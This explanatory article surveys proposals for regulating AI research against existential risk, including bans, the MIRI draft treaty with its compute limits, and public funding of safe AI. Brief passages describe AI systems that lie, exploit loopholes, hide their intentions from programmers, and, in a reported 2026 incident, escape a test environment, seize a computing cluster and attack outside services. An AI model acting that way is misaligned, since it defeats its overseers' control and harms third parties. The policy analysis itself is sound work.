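# Regulating AI research against existential risk: bans, verification and public funding

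## What it means to regulate AI research

Regulating AI research means using law, treaties or public money to influence which AI research people do. Most AI rules so far apply later, to the products companies sell and how customers use them. Rules on research would apply to the work of finding out how to build more capable systems. The people who propose them mostly want to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Many critics share that aim but doubt that such rules are a good way to achieve it.

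### Why some researchers fear extinction

The feared technology is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Older papers more often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks, including new ones. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the usual reasons for the fear and then surveys proposed responses.

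The reasoning starts with employers, who have cause to replace people with machines that do the job as well and cost less. A society that keeps making this switch hands over more and more decisions until it can hardly take them back. A great deal then depends on what goals the machines pursue, and nobody knows how to write human values down completely. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to supply. The problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend is called alignment. If alignment fails, a capable system could come into conflict with people even without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach after a shutdown.

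Sotala and Yampolskiy also explain why progress could look manageable for years and then jump with little warning. Suppose AI systems take over part of AI research and do it in negligible time, while people still do a share *h* of the work. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the whole project then runs 1/*h* times as fast. That is twice as fast when people do half the work and a hundred times as fast when they do one hundredth.

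Other scholars reject one step or another of the argument. Some considered AGI remote, some expected machines to have no motive for acting against people, and the survey found no consensus on dates even among specialists. If the argument is right, though, the danger begins when a capable enough system exists, whether or not anybody sells it. Sotala and Yampolskiy hold that a solution must make nearly all AGIs safe or keep the unsafe ones from doing considerable harm. For these reasons, interest in regulation extends to research as well as products.

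### Research, training, deployment and use

A rule about AI can apply at four stages: research, training, deployment and use. Research is the search for new methods, such as a better design for a neural network or a technique for interpreting what happens inside one. Training uses methods, computers and data to create or improve a particular model. Deployment makes the finished model available as a commercial product, an internal tool or a free download. Use is what people then do with it.

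Regulating how a technology is used is different from regulating its sale, its manufacture or the research behind it. A speed limit, for example, restricts how people drive, but dealers can still sell cars that go twice the limit, factories can still build them, and engineers can still design faster engines. A ban on research into faster engines, by itself, would not stop people from speeding in existing cars.

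Rules on training or using AI models can also restrict research. Engineers test new methods largely by training models with them, so a limit on training also restricts some experiments, though not small ones or work done on paper. Laboratories can also use a finished model to write and test code for the next one. When AI systems do most of this work in place of people, it is called automated AI research, and a rule on using models would then restrict research too.

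AI research has two broad aims. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing. Safety research tries to make them aligned, understandable or harder to misuse. Nearly everyone in the dispute wants more safety research. They disagree about how to handle capabilities research and whether anyone can separate it from safety research.

### Compute, algorithms and data

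AI progress has three inputs. Data are the examples a model learns from, such as text, images and computer code. Algorithms are the methods for learning from them. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

By a common estimate, training a language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference, which means running the finished model, takes about 2 × *N* FLOP per token. A thousand-token answer from this model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, one thirty-billionth of the compute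 used in training, though a popular service gives many answers.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express their computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a chip the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. It performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the numerical precision usual in training. Ten thousand H100-equivalents working at 40 per cent of their top speed would finish the training run above in about 17 days.

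Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. If it halves the requirement, five thousand chips can do in 17 days what used to take ten thousand chips the same time. A legal limit at a fixed number of FLOP therefore grows looser over time, unless the regulator keeps lowering it or somebody slows the research that produces better methods. Some people who would limit training want to restrict research for this reason. But algorithms are harder to control than chips, which an inspector can count, because a person can memorize a new algorithm and take it elsewhere.

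### The instruments

A prohibition forbids a kind of work and punishes those who do it. Monitoring or licensing allows the work if the researcher reports it, admits inspectors or gets permission beforehand. "Restricted research" means research that a treaty or law would either ban or allow only under monitoring. Both approaches need verification, which is any process that gives one party justified confidence that another is following the rules.

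Public funding is a gentler way to regulate research. A government can attach conditions to its grants, such as requiring a university to submit risky projects to a review board, but these bind only grant recipients, so a company that pays for its own research can ignore them. A government can also subsidize safety research, without forbidding any other work, in the hope that safety research keeps ahead of the danger.

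A state can easily combine these instruments. For example, it might license large training runs and subsidise safety research without prohibiting anything. It is therefore more useful to describe a proposal by which instruments it uses, and at which of the four points from research to use it applies them, than as "for or against regulation".

### Joy's call for relinquishment and the replies

Samuel Butler called for a war on machines in 1863, but the modern dispute began with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a magazine essay by the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from twentieth-century weapons in two ways. Their products can copy themselves, so one accident or attack can multiply. The technologies also need no rare materials or large plants, so knowledge alone might let a small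 group do immense damage. He thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030.

Joy considered defensive shields and rejected them as too slow to build and as dangerous as the things they would stop. He thought emigrating into space was no better. That left relinquishment, by which he meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. The United States reasoned that such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country that develops them creates a new threat to itself. International conventions followed against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

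Joy acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult because verification gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. Nuclear technology separates fairly well into civil and military parts, and radioactivity makes tests detectable. The newer fields have no such division, and companies pursue them for profit. Joy therefore expected verification to require inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and in computer networks as well as laboratories. He expected people to resist the resulting threat to privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

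Kurzweil (2000), whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, wrote the best-known reply, *Promise and Peril*. He accepted the dangers but argued that Joy's remedy was too broad. Nanotechnology, he wrote, comes from countless projects that make things smaller for different reasons, and banning so wide a field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, together with regulatory oversight, technical defences and police surveillance. However, both of his worked examples come from nanotechnology, and he named no line of AI research that people should give up. AI is the harder case because nobody has found an equally clear description of what to avoid.

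Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply from an organisation that promotes the technological enhancement of human beings, is more hostile to relinquishment. It argues that six billion people will never all agree to hold back, and that if only the conscientious do so, they leave themselves defenceless against everyone else. It adds that delay would let people die whom new medicine would have saved. The essay also argues that relinquishment would not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because the search for knowledge and human self-transformation matter more than mere survival. Evidence about treaties or inspections could not settle that disagreement over values.

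Brown and Duguid (2000), two researchers connected with Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, thought Joy had failed to take society into account. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* recalled 1950s forecasts that every home would have its own nuclear power plant. Protesters, worried neighbours, government regulators and treaties drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Brown and Duguid also wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. That judgement has not held up, but their historical point does not depend on it. The nuclear example is not really an argument against rules, since regulators and treaties helped slow the technology.

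Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to relinquish. In the extracts in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he points out that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad on balance, yet Joy wanted such judgements made in advance. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, the two men later found that they both rejected Joy's remedy, Kurzweil because of the benefits forgone and Dertouzos because he thought reason was such a poor guide to where technologies lead. Dertouzos's argument is an early form of the objection that regulators cannot identify dangerous research. But if nobody can foresee which research will do harm, funding agencies will also struggle to predict which research will be beneficial.

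### The survey of 2015

The number of proposals had grown by the time Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote their survey. The survey separated proposals for designing safe machines from proposals for action by society, and within the second group it distinguished "regulate research" from "relinquish technology".

The survey groups proposals to "regulate research" into four categories, including review boards, support for safe AGI research, and differential progress. Review boards would work like the committees that oversee university experiments on people, and could respond to AGI research with anything from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk. Grant Wilson drafted the most detailed scheme, a treaty requiring states to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research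 once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern" about it. On support for safe AGI research, the survey cites the legal scholar John McGinnis, who wanted government to fund such work without regulating other AI research. Differential progress means gaining risk-reducing knowledge before risk-increasing knowledge, through boards, grants or both.

International mass surveillance is the most drastic of the four. It would be used to enforce the rules in every country, because a single one outside them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Carl Shulman suggested that AI could help, with machine inspectors that have access to everything but can report only violations. Sotala and Yampolskiy called large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and politically unlikely for the sake of AGI alone. They noted that the amount a treaty would need depends on how easily a group could build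 AGI in secret. Several of their sources thought this far easier than secretly building a nuclear weapon, but Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that advanced research tends to need large investments that others might notice. Since they wrote, training the leading models has come to require many thousands of specialised chips, which strengthens their observation for training.

They were "generally supportive" of regulation but said that the most effective approach remained unclear. They thought many technologies had been successfully brought under international regulation, and they considered an arms race over AGI one of the worst possible outcomes. But they also saw many obstacles. A country that broke an agreement could gain a military and economic advantage, lobbyists could oppose the rules, and researchers who resented them might comply only with the letter. Negotiations might not start until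 after a dramatic advance, and might then finish too late. They more strongly supported funding research into safe AGI, and in their conclusions agreed with those who consider it the primary solution.

The survey's category "relinquish technology" covers outlawing AGI and restricting hardware. Bill McKibben, writing mainly about genetic engineering, had cited as precedents China's withdrawal from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s, but the survey notes that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. Joy had relied on the precedent of biological weapons. The survey reports James Hughes's objection that countries gave up those weapons but kept peaceful biotechnology, whereas AGI research offers no clear line between the safe and the dangerous. On hardware, Anthony Berglas proposed halting production of more powerful processors and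 destroying existing ones, but the survey cites a later personal communication in which he said he no longer believed this could work. Gwern Branwen argued that governments could easily regulate chip factories because they are few, expensive and centralised.

Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider relinquishment viable. They knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had permanently given up, and no theoretical reason to expect one. This objection applies to permanently abandoning a whole technology, but two of the schemes they describe, Wilson's treaty and a ban that lasts until solutions exist, are temporary. They classify a review board with the power to impose complete bans as regulation, though it could stop as much research as some proposals they classify as relinquishment.

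### Where the positions part

Advocates of a ban now have a draft treaty. Some of their opponents would rather fund beneficial AI, and others would regulate models and their use while leaving research free. They disagree about whether a regulator can recognise dangerous research before its results are in, which Dertouzos denied but every review board has to assume. They also disagree about whether inspectors can find covert projects, meaning prohibited AI development that a state or company hides from them. The answer may differ between large training runs, which need buildings full of chips, and research, which may need only a few people and a modest number of computers. Another question is whether governments would accept restrictions on so profitable a technology, and keep to them once a rival seemed close to an advantage. It is also disputed whether public funding for safety research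 makes AI safer, or mostly pays for work that would have happened anyway or that also makes AI systems more capable.

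## The case for an international ban on dangerous AI research

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have drafted a full treaty for such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's articles, a commentary and historical precedents. A conference version with the same title came out in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, but they want a worked-out text ready in case that changes.

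### Why they want a halt

Scher and colleagues start from expert opinion rather than trying to prove that superintelligence would kill everyone. They write that many specialists see around a 10 per cent chance that future AI causes human extinction. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least that chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, supposing that AI comes to outperform people at every task. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is weak in one respect, because engineers estimate the risk of reactor accidents from tested parts and operating records, whereas the survey collected opinions about machines nobody has built. But the argument holds even if the 10 per cent estimate is far too high, since a hundredth of it is still a one-in-a-thousand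 chance that everybody dies.

Proponents of a ban doubt that alignment will be ready in time, partly because of how developers make AI models. An automated training process sets a model's hundreds of billions of parameters. Nobody can identify a model's goals from those parameters or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Developers also still fail at easier problems. Users find inputs that make models produce output their developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. These failures are good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about what careful researchers could achieve in twenty years, which is the time proponents want a ban to provide.

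Supporters of a ban argue that licensing would not solve the problem, because regulators do not know how to align a superintelligence either. They also reject waiting for clearer warning signs, because nobody can predict how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to police its use, which would require more invasive methods.

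Scher and colleagues want a halt that covers the whole world and could last for decades, because a pause by only one or two countries would let others catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but everyone else continued, the next contender would probably need a couple of years.

### What the draft would forbid

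The draft's central rule prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs an advance report, including all code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without permission.

The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore adds a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of old models. Its technical staff could grant exceptions for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology.

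A second rule would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site, and states would have 120 days to move larger clusters into such sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The rule would therefore affect some academics but almost no private individuals.

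The draft also bans or monitors research that would make general-purpose AI markedly more capable or cheaper to train, or would help people evade inspection. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A prosecutor would not have to prove intent.

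An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto proposals from the technical staff. An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book that predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. This draft contains the same training limits but gives control to a group of fifteen states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions would need only a majority.

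The two-member Council fits the distribution of power better, because no AI treaty could work without those two countries. But a surprise inspection would need the Council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own soil. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts. If a state or group persisted in building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

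### Why chip limits need research limits

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but include them because algorithmic progress would continue under a limit on compute. Finke (2026) agrees in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute cap alone would not pause AI development, even if governments set it below what companies commonly use.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly the limits could erode. In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is 40 per cent of its top speed. Sixteen of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take

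10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. Few people would attempt that in secret. But suppose algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given capability by *g* every year. After *t* years, the same sixteen chips could produce the same capability in five years divided by *gᵗ*.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Training time after one year of progress | After two years | After three years | When one H100 can replace sixteen |
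|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 days | 450 days | 230 days | 4.0 years |
| 2.83 | 640 days | 230 days | 80 days | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 600 days | 200 days | 67 days | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 300 days | 50 days | 8 days | 1.5 years |

Scher and colleagues start from a training time of two years instead of five because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and chips working at half their top speed. Their assumptions shorten every training time in the table by a factor of about two and a half. Two years of threefold annual progress would then cut the two-year run to about 80 days.

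A model of this kind would not be a superintelligence. The authors chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they believe that models trained at that scale with current algorithms are safe. The worry is that algorithms would improve during a halt lasting decades. A $500,000 cluster of sixteen chips performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, about five hundred times as much. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in less than six years the cluster could match such a run with a year's work. This would take about nine years at twofold annual progress and about three and a half at sixfold.

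How fast algorithms improve is uncertain. Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that study's estimate more exactly, as a doubling of efficiency every eight months, or a 2.83-fold increase a year. The second and third rows of the table therefore come from the same study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year.

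*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measured progress by comparing models with similar training budgets. Yearly gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. These units do not convert directly into the multiples above, but the sixteenfold spread suggests that even the range of two to six may be too narrow. The method is also fragile, because a single difference between models could appear as an improvement of 5¹² (more than two hundred million) times a year.

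*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises a more serious problem for the case for research limits. Ho's study and others like it measure progress over time, but training budgets grew about fourfold a year during the same period. Some improvements help mainly in large training runs, so much of the measured progress may come from larger budgets, and comparatively little from a steady flow of new ideas. If so, a cap on training would itself slow algorithmic progress, and the table overstates what sixteen chips could gain. The paper acknowledges that its experiments are not exhaustive, but they are still a reason to treat the threefold rate as a forecast for a world without a cap.

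Slower average progress would not remove the danger of a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. A cut of that size would shorten the five-year run in the example above to about 250 days. Regulators can lower their thresholds in step with steady progress, but a jump might give them little warning.

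Another approach to AI might also replace deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and need far fewer chips. Chip limits would do almost nothing to stop such an approach. Scher and colleagues cannot name one that is about to succeed, but they point out that current models need far more data to learn than a person does, which suggests that much more efficient methods remain to be found.

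A government could keep lowering the chip limit instead of restricting research. At threefold annual progress, however, a limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would have to fall to about two after two years, and it would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor those and consider it morally undesirable to try. Chip limits with a safety margin might be enough for a halt of a year or two. If the halt had to last decades, it would be hard to avoid choosing between controlling researchers and monitoring home computers, unless progress under a cap turns out to be very slow.

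### Defence, automated research and authoritarianism

Societies usually deal with a dangerous technology by building defences and adapting to it. Scher and colleagues object that some attacks are cheap while defence against them is infeasible, and they suggest biological weapons as an example. Even where defence wins in the end, it may lag behind attack. For example, AI systems may be able to attack critical computer networks before other AI systems have secured them. They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that AI will lead to at least one technology that is catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

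That claim is confident for one based on a few possible examples. The reply is much more convincing when the attacker is a misaligned superintelligence, because defenders would need AI of similar ability and could trust it only if they had already solved alignment. Against criminals who use weaker systems, defenders may have more money and compute, and Scher and colleagues do not show that the defenders would lose. Governments could also use the time during a halt to protect their infrastructure, so a halt is compatible with defence.

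A harder objection is that AI systems might soon automate alignment research, so a short pause could be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if developers became much more cautious. But they think early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable systems would increase the danger the research is meant to remove. The plan also requires the early systems to be either already aligned or misaligned but still useful while kept under control. Scher and colleagues find both unlikely at first sight.

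They give little evidence for that last judgement. AI systems may become able to test ideas and find errors before they can overpower anyone, and the reply does not rule this out. Their draft would allow some of this work, because people could keep using existing models during a halt. The reply's argument about confidence is stronger. Somebody has to check an alignment method before trusting a superintelligence to it, and if people cannot check it themselves, they must rely on the systems whose trustworthiness is in question. This supports a longer halt than the optimists want, but does not establish how long it should be.

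Automated research also creates a problem for the treaty. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because, as of August 2025, using existing models did not obviously seem to advance superintelligence much. Models have improved considerably since then. If a model that people already have can do serious capabilities research, a treaty that stops training but permits use leaves open an important route to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring use would be more invasive, and that it may become impossible if governments wait too long.

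Critics also fear that the plan would enable authoritarianism, since it centralises computing and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications, and that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control could limit abuse.

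The comparison assumes that a superintelligence would obey the handful of people ruling through it, but the authors do not expect developers to solve alignment in time. The reply therefore works best for readers who are more optimistic about alignment than the authors are. Existing surveillance shows that such powers are feasible, but not that they are harmless. Multilateral control, one of the draft's own safeguards, is also weak because it would at first involve only two governments, one of them a one-party state, instead of the fifteen in the earlier text. The draft's whistleblower protections are strong, but they cover people who report treaty violations or other extinction risks. A researcher whose government misuses the treaty against her would need a different remedy.

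### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions but leave the details open. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over some years and an established consensus that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

Finke examines how to fill them in, assuming a compute cap like theirs that governments would raise in stages. He calls whatever triggers an increase a "relaxation condition". He surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the ozone layer and the climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Instead, they mostly contain procedures for states that want to leave early.

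In his analysis, a good condition should track the real danger, and everyone should be able to tell when the parties have met it. It should also leave states enough freedom that they will sign, and preferably have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but the danger may be just as great by then, and companies that expect the treaty to lapse can spend the time preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents is also easy to observe, but it is poor evidence about more powerful systems, and anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident.

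Finke thinks progress in safety research and social preparation would track the danger best. That progress is difficult to measure, as one of his examples shows. Andy Zou and colleagues had testers spend 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. In an open public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had accepted the first result as proof of safety under a treaty, they would have relaxed its limits too early. A council of experts could weigh such evidence, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter most and might refuse to sign a treaty that bound them to its verdict.

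Finke would postpone the decision on when to relax the restrictions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke includes this right mainly because he assumes that some capable country may stay outside the agreement. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, which would give other members time to make sure that the departing state did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence.

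The two plans differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay in place until both Council members accept a change, so one cautious government can prolong the halt. Under Finke's plan, the agreement ends unless its members agree to extend it, so an impatient government may be able to end it. Scher and colleagues write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. If they are right about the danger, their default of keeping the limits is safer. But a government that doubts them will find Finke's plan easier to sign, which matters because a treaty offers no protection if the main powers refuse to sign it.

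### Who supports which ban

Far more people have endorsed the general idea of a ban than this particular treaty. In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, and the total later passed 71,000.

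Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to implement this demand. The statement does not mention chips, FLOP limits or research controls, so a person can sign it while rejecting all three. It also requires public consent before the prohibition ends, a condition that Scher and colleagues do not list. The signatures therefore show broad support for the goal, but not how many signatories would accept a ban on publishing a more efficient training algorithm.

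In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a national version, a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The permanent ban is stricter than the prohibitions in the statement and the MIRI draft, which are meant to end once certain conditions hold. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

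The bill would also direct American policy towards international agreements and export controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Casar said that it targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human help. Like the MIRI draft, it would therefore apply to some AI research. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* contrasts the proposal with President Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly the day before, in which he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

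## The case for funding beneficial AI instead of banning research

An alternative to a treaty like MIRI's is to leave AI research unrestricted and subsidise the part that would make AI safe. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made this case in a 2010 law review essay, *Accelerating AI*. He wanted the United States to support civilian research into "friendly AI", meaning AI with human-like cognitive abilities that will not decide on its own to harm people.

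The term came from the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that later became MIRI. Its position was very different then. According to McGinnis, the institute considered relinquishment infeasible and seemed to want governments to stay out of the field altogether, so he was asking for more government action than the institute was.

### McGinnis's argument

McGinnis does not number his premises, but the essay rests on five.

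1. AI need not be hostile. People put their own welfare first because evolution favoured ancestors who did. AI has no such history, so nobody should assume that it will seek power or evade constraints. McGinnis concedes that a will to power might emerge anyway, for example if developers made versions of a system compete in a kind of tournament. He thinks indifference to human welfare is the greater problem, but one "much more easily cured" than malevolence, because programmers can make a system weigh human values.
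2. Bans and heavy regulation would not work. A treaty would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament. AI is also harder to verify than nuclear weapons, because many routes lead to it and researchers can work in a garage. Even scientists who had sworn Joy's oath would have trouble keeping it, since they cannot predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run. A country would struggle to enforce a ban on its own residents too, given how much money they could make by breaking it.
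3. Restraint by some countries would empower the worst ones. Military strength depends increasingly on computing, so if the United States held back, rogue states would have more reason to go ahead. McGinnis regards American power as a main support of world peace and concludes that everyone would lose.
4. Public support makes friendly AI likelier to come first. Funding would give developers a reason to take safety seriously. If the resulting systems kept "a head start in calculating power", they could help find defences against more dangerous ones.
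5. Better AI helps society judge other technologies. Biotechnology and nanotechnology change faster than officials can study them. AI could sort the data, suggest hypotheses and run simulations, and so warn of some dangers early and show that other fears are groundless.

Only the claims about enforcement and rival states count against a ban. If friendly AI is possible and subsidies would speed up its development, a government has reason to fund it, but it could still restrict other research. The fifth premise supports faster AI progress in general. However, McGinnis limits it to AI that "remains beneficent", so it gives no reason to hurry before somebody knows how to keep AI beneficent.

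McGinnis writes that the government does not know enough to list what a friendly AI project must do, or even to define the end result clearly. He therefore doubts a prize would work and prefers the model of the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick projects that both advance AI and include suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow only if it showed results.

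These panels would have to make the sort of prediction that McGinnis thinks scientists cannot make when they try to obey a ban. He could reply that the panels' mistakes would matter less, because backing a useless project wastes some money, while a regulator who overlooks a dangerous one may allow a catastrophe. But this reply covers only useless projects, and because the panels would favour work that advances AI, some of their grants could also help people build dangerous systems.

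### What has changed since 2010

McGinnis's remark about garages no longer holds for leading models because of the chips now required to train them, though it still fits much of the work on algorithms. He expected prohibitions to fail "at least under current technology and current geopolitics", which allowed for such a change.

Large computing budgets also undermine his plan for getting friendly AI first. A small grant programme cannot stay ahead of the biggest technology companies in computing power. It could still develop safety methods, but these would help only if the companies adopted them. His argument therefore also needs a reason why companies would use methods that may slow them down or cost them money.

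McGinnis's claim that indifference is easy to cure has held up least well. He imagined programmers writing human values into a system, which developers cannot do with today's trained models. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, researchers now expect misalignment by default. A system can also be dangerous without an evolved will to power. An exchange on the economics website Econlib gives the standard example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, but which would hide its intentions from its programmers until it was nearly certain of success.

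Recent events give some support to this worry. According to a 2026 report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July 2026 to break out of a restricted test environment. They took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that a leading company could not reliably keep its models within limits, a problem McGinnis expected to be manageable. It is not evidence of malevolence, and it was far from an attempt to destroy humanity.

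McGinnis's point about rival states still largely holds. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, but that its models are only about eight months ahead. If the United States stopped alone, it would soon lose that lead. However, McGinnis's examples of states that would reject a treaty were Iran and North Korea, and neither is a leading AI developer. An agreement between the United States and China could now cover most frontier development, so a treaty looks less hopeless than when he wrote, even if the two governments distrust each other.

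It is still hard to predict which discoveries will matter. The hope that AI would help people assess other technologies has partly come true. Companies already use AI models to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers do. In biology, though, the Institute for Progress expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, because attacks depend mostly on information and practical know-how, while defence also needs factories and other physical infrastructure. More capable AI may therefore give better warning of a biological danger while also making it worse.

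### Differential technological development

Another tradition combines subsidies with restraint. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development, which he defined as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He particularly wanted to accelerate technologies that protect people from other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, a government would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as it could.

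Bostrom was almost as doubtful about bans as McGinnis. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But governments may still be able to influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. McGinnis would change the order only by speeding up friendly AI, while Bostrom would also slow down dangerous technologies.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in eight years and the protection against it in twelve, leaving people exposed for four years. If grants bring the protection forward by three years, the exposure falls to one year, and delaying the dangerous technology by a year would remove it. But if the same grants also bring the danger forward by two years, the danger arrives in year six and the protection in year nine, leaving three years of exposure. Funding helps only if it speeds up the protection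 by more than it speeds up the danger. Grants from McGinnis's panels might not do this, since the panels would choose projects that advance AI.

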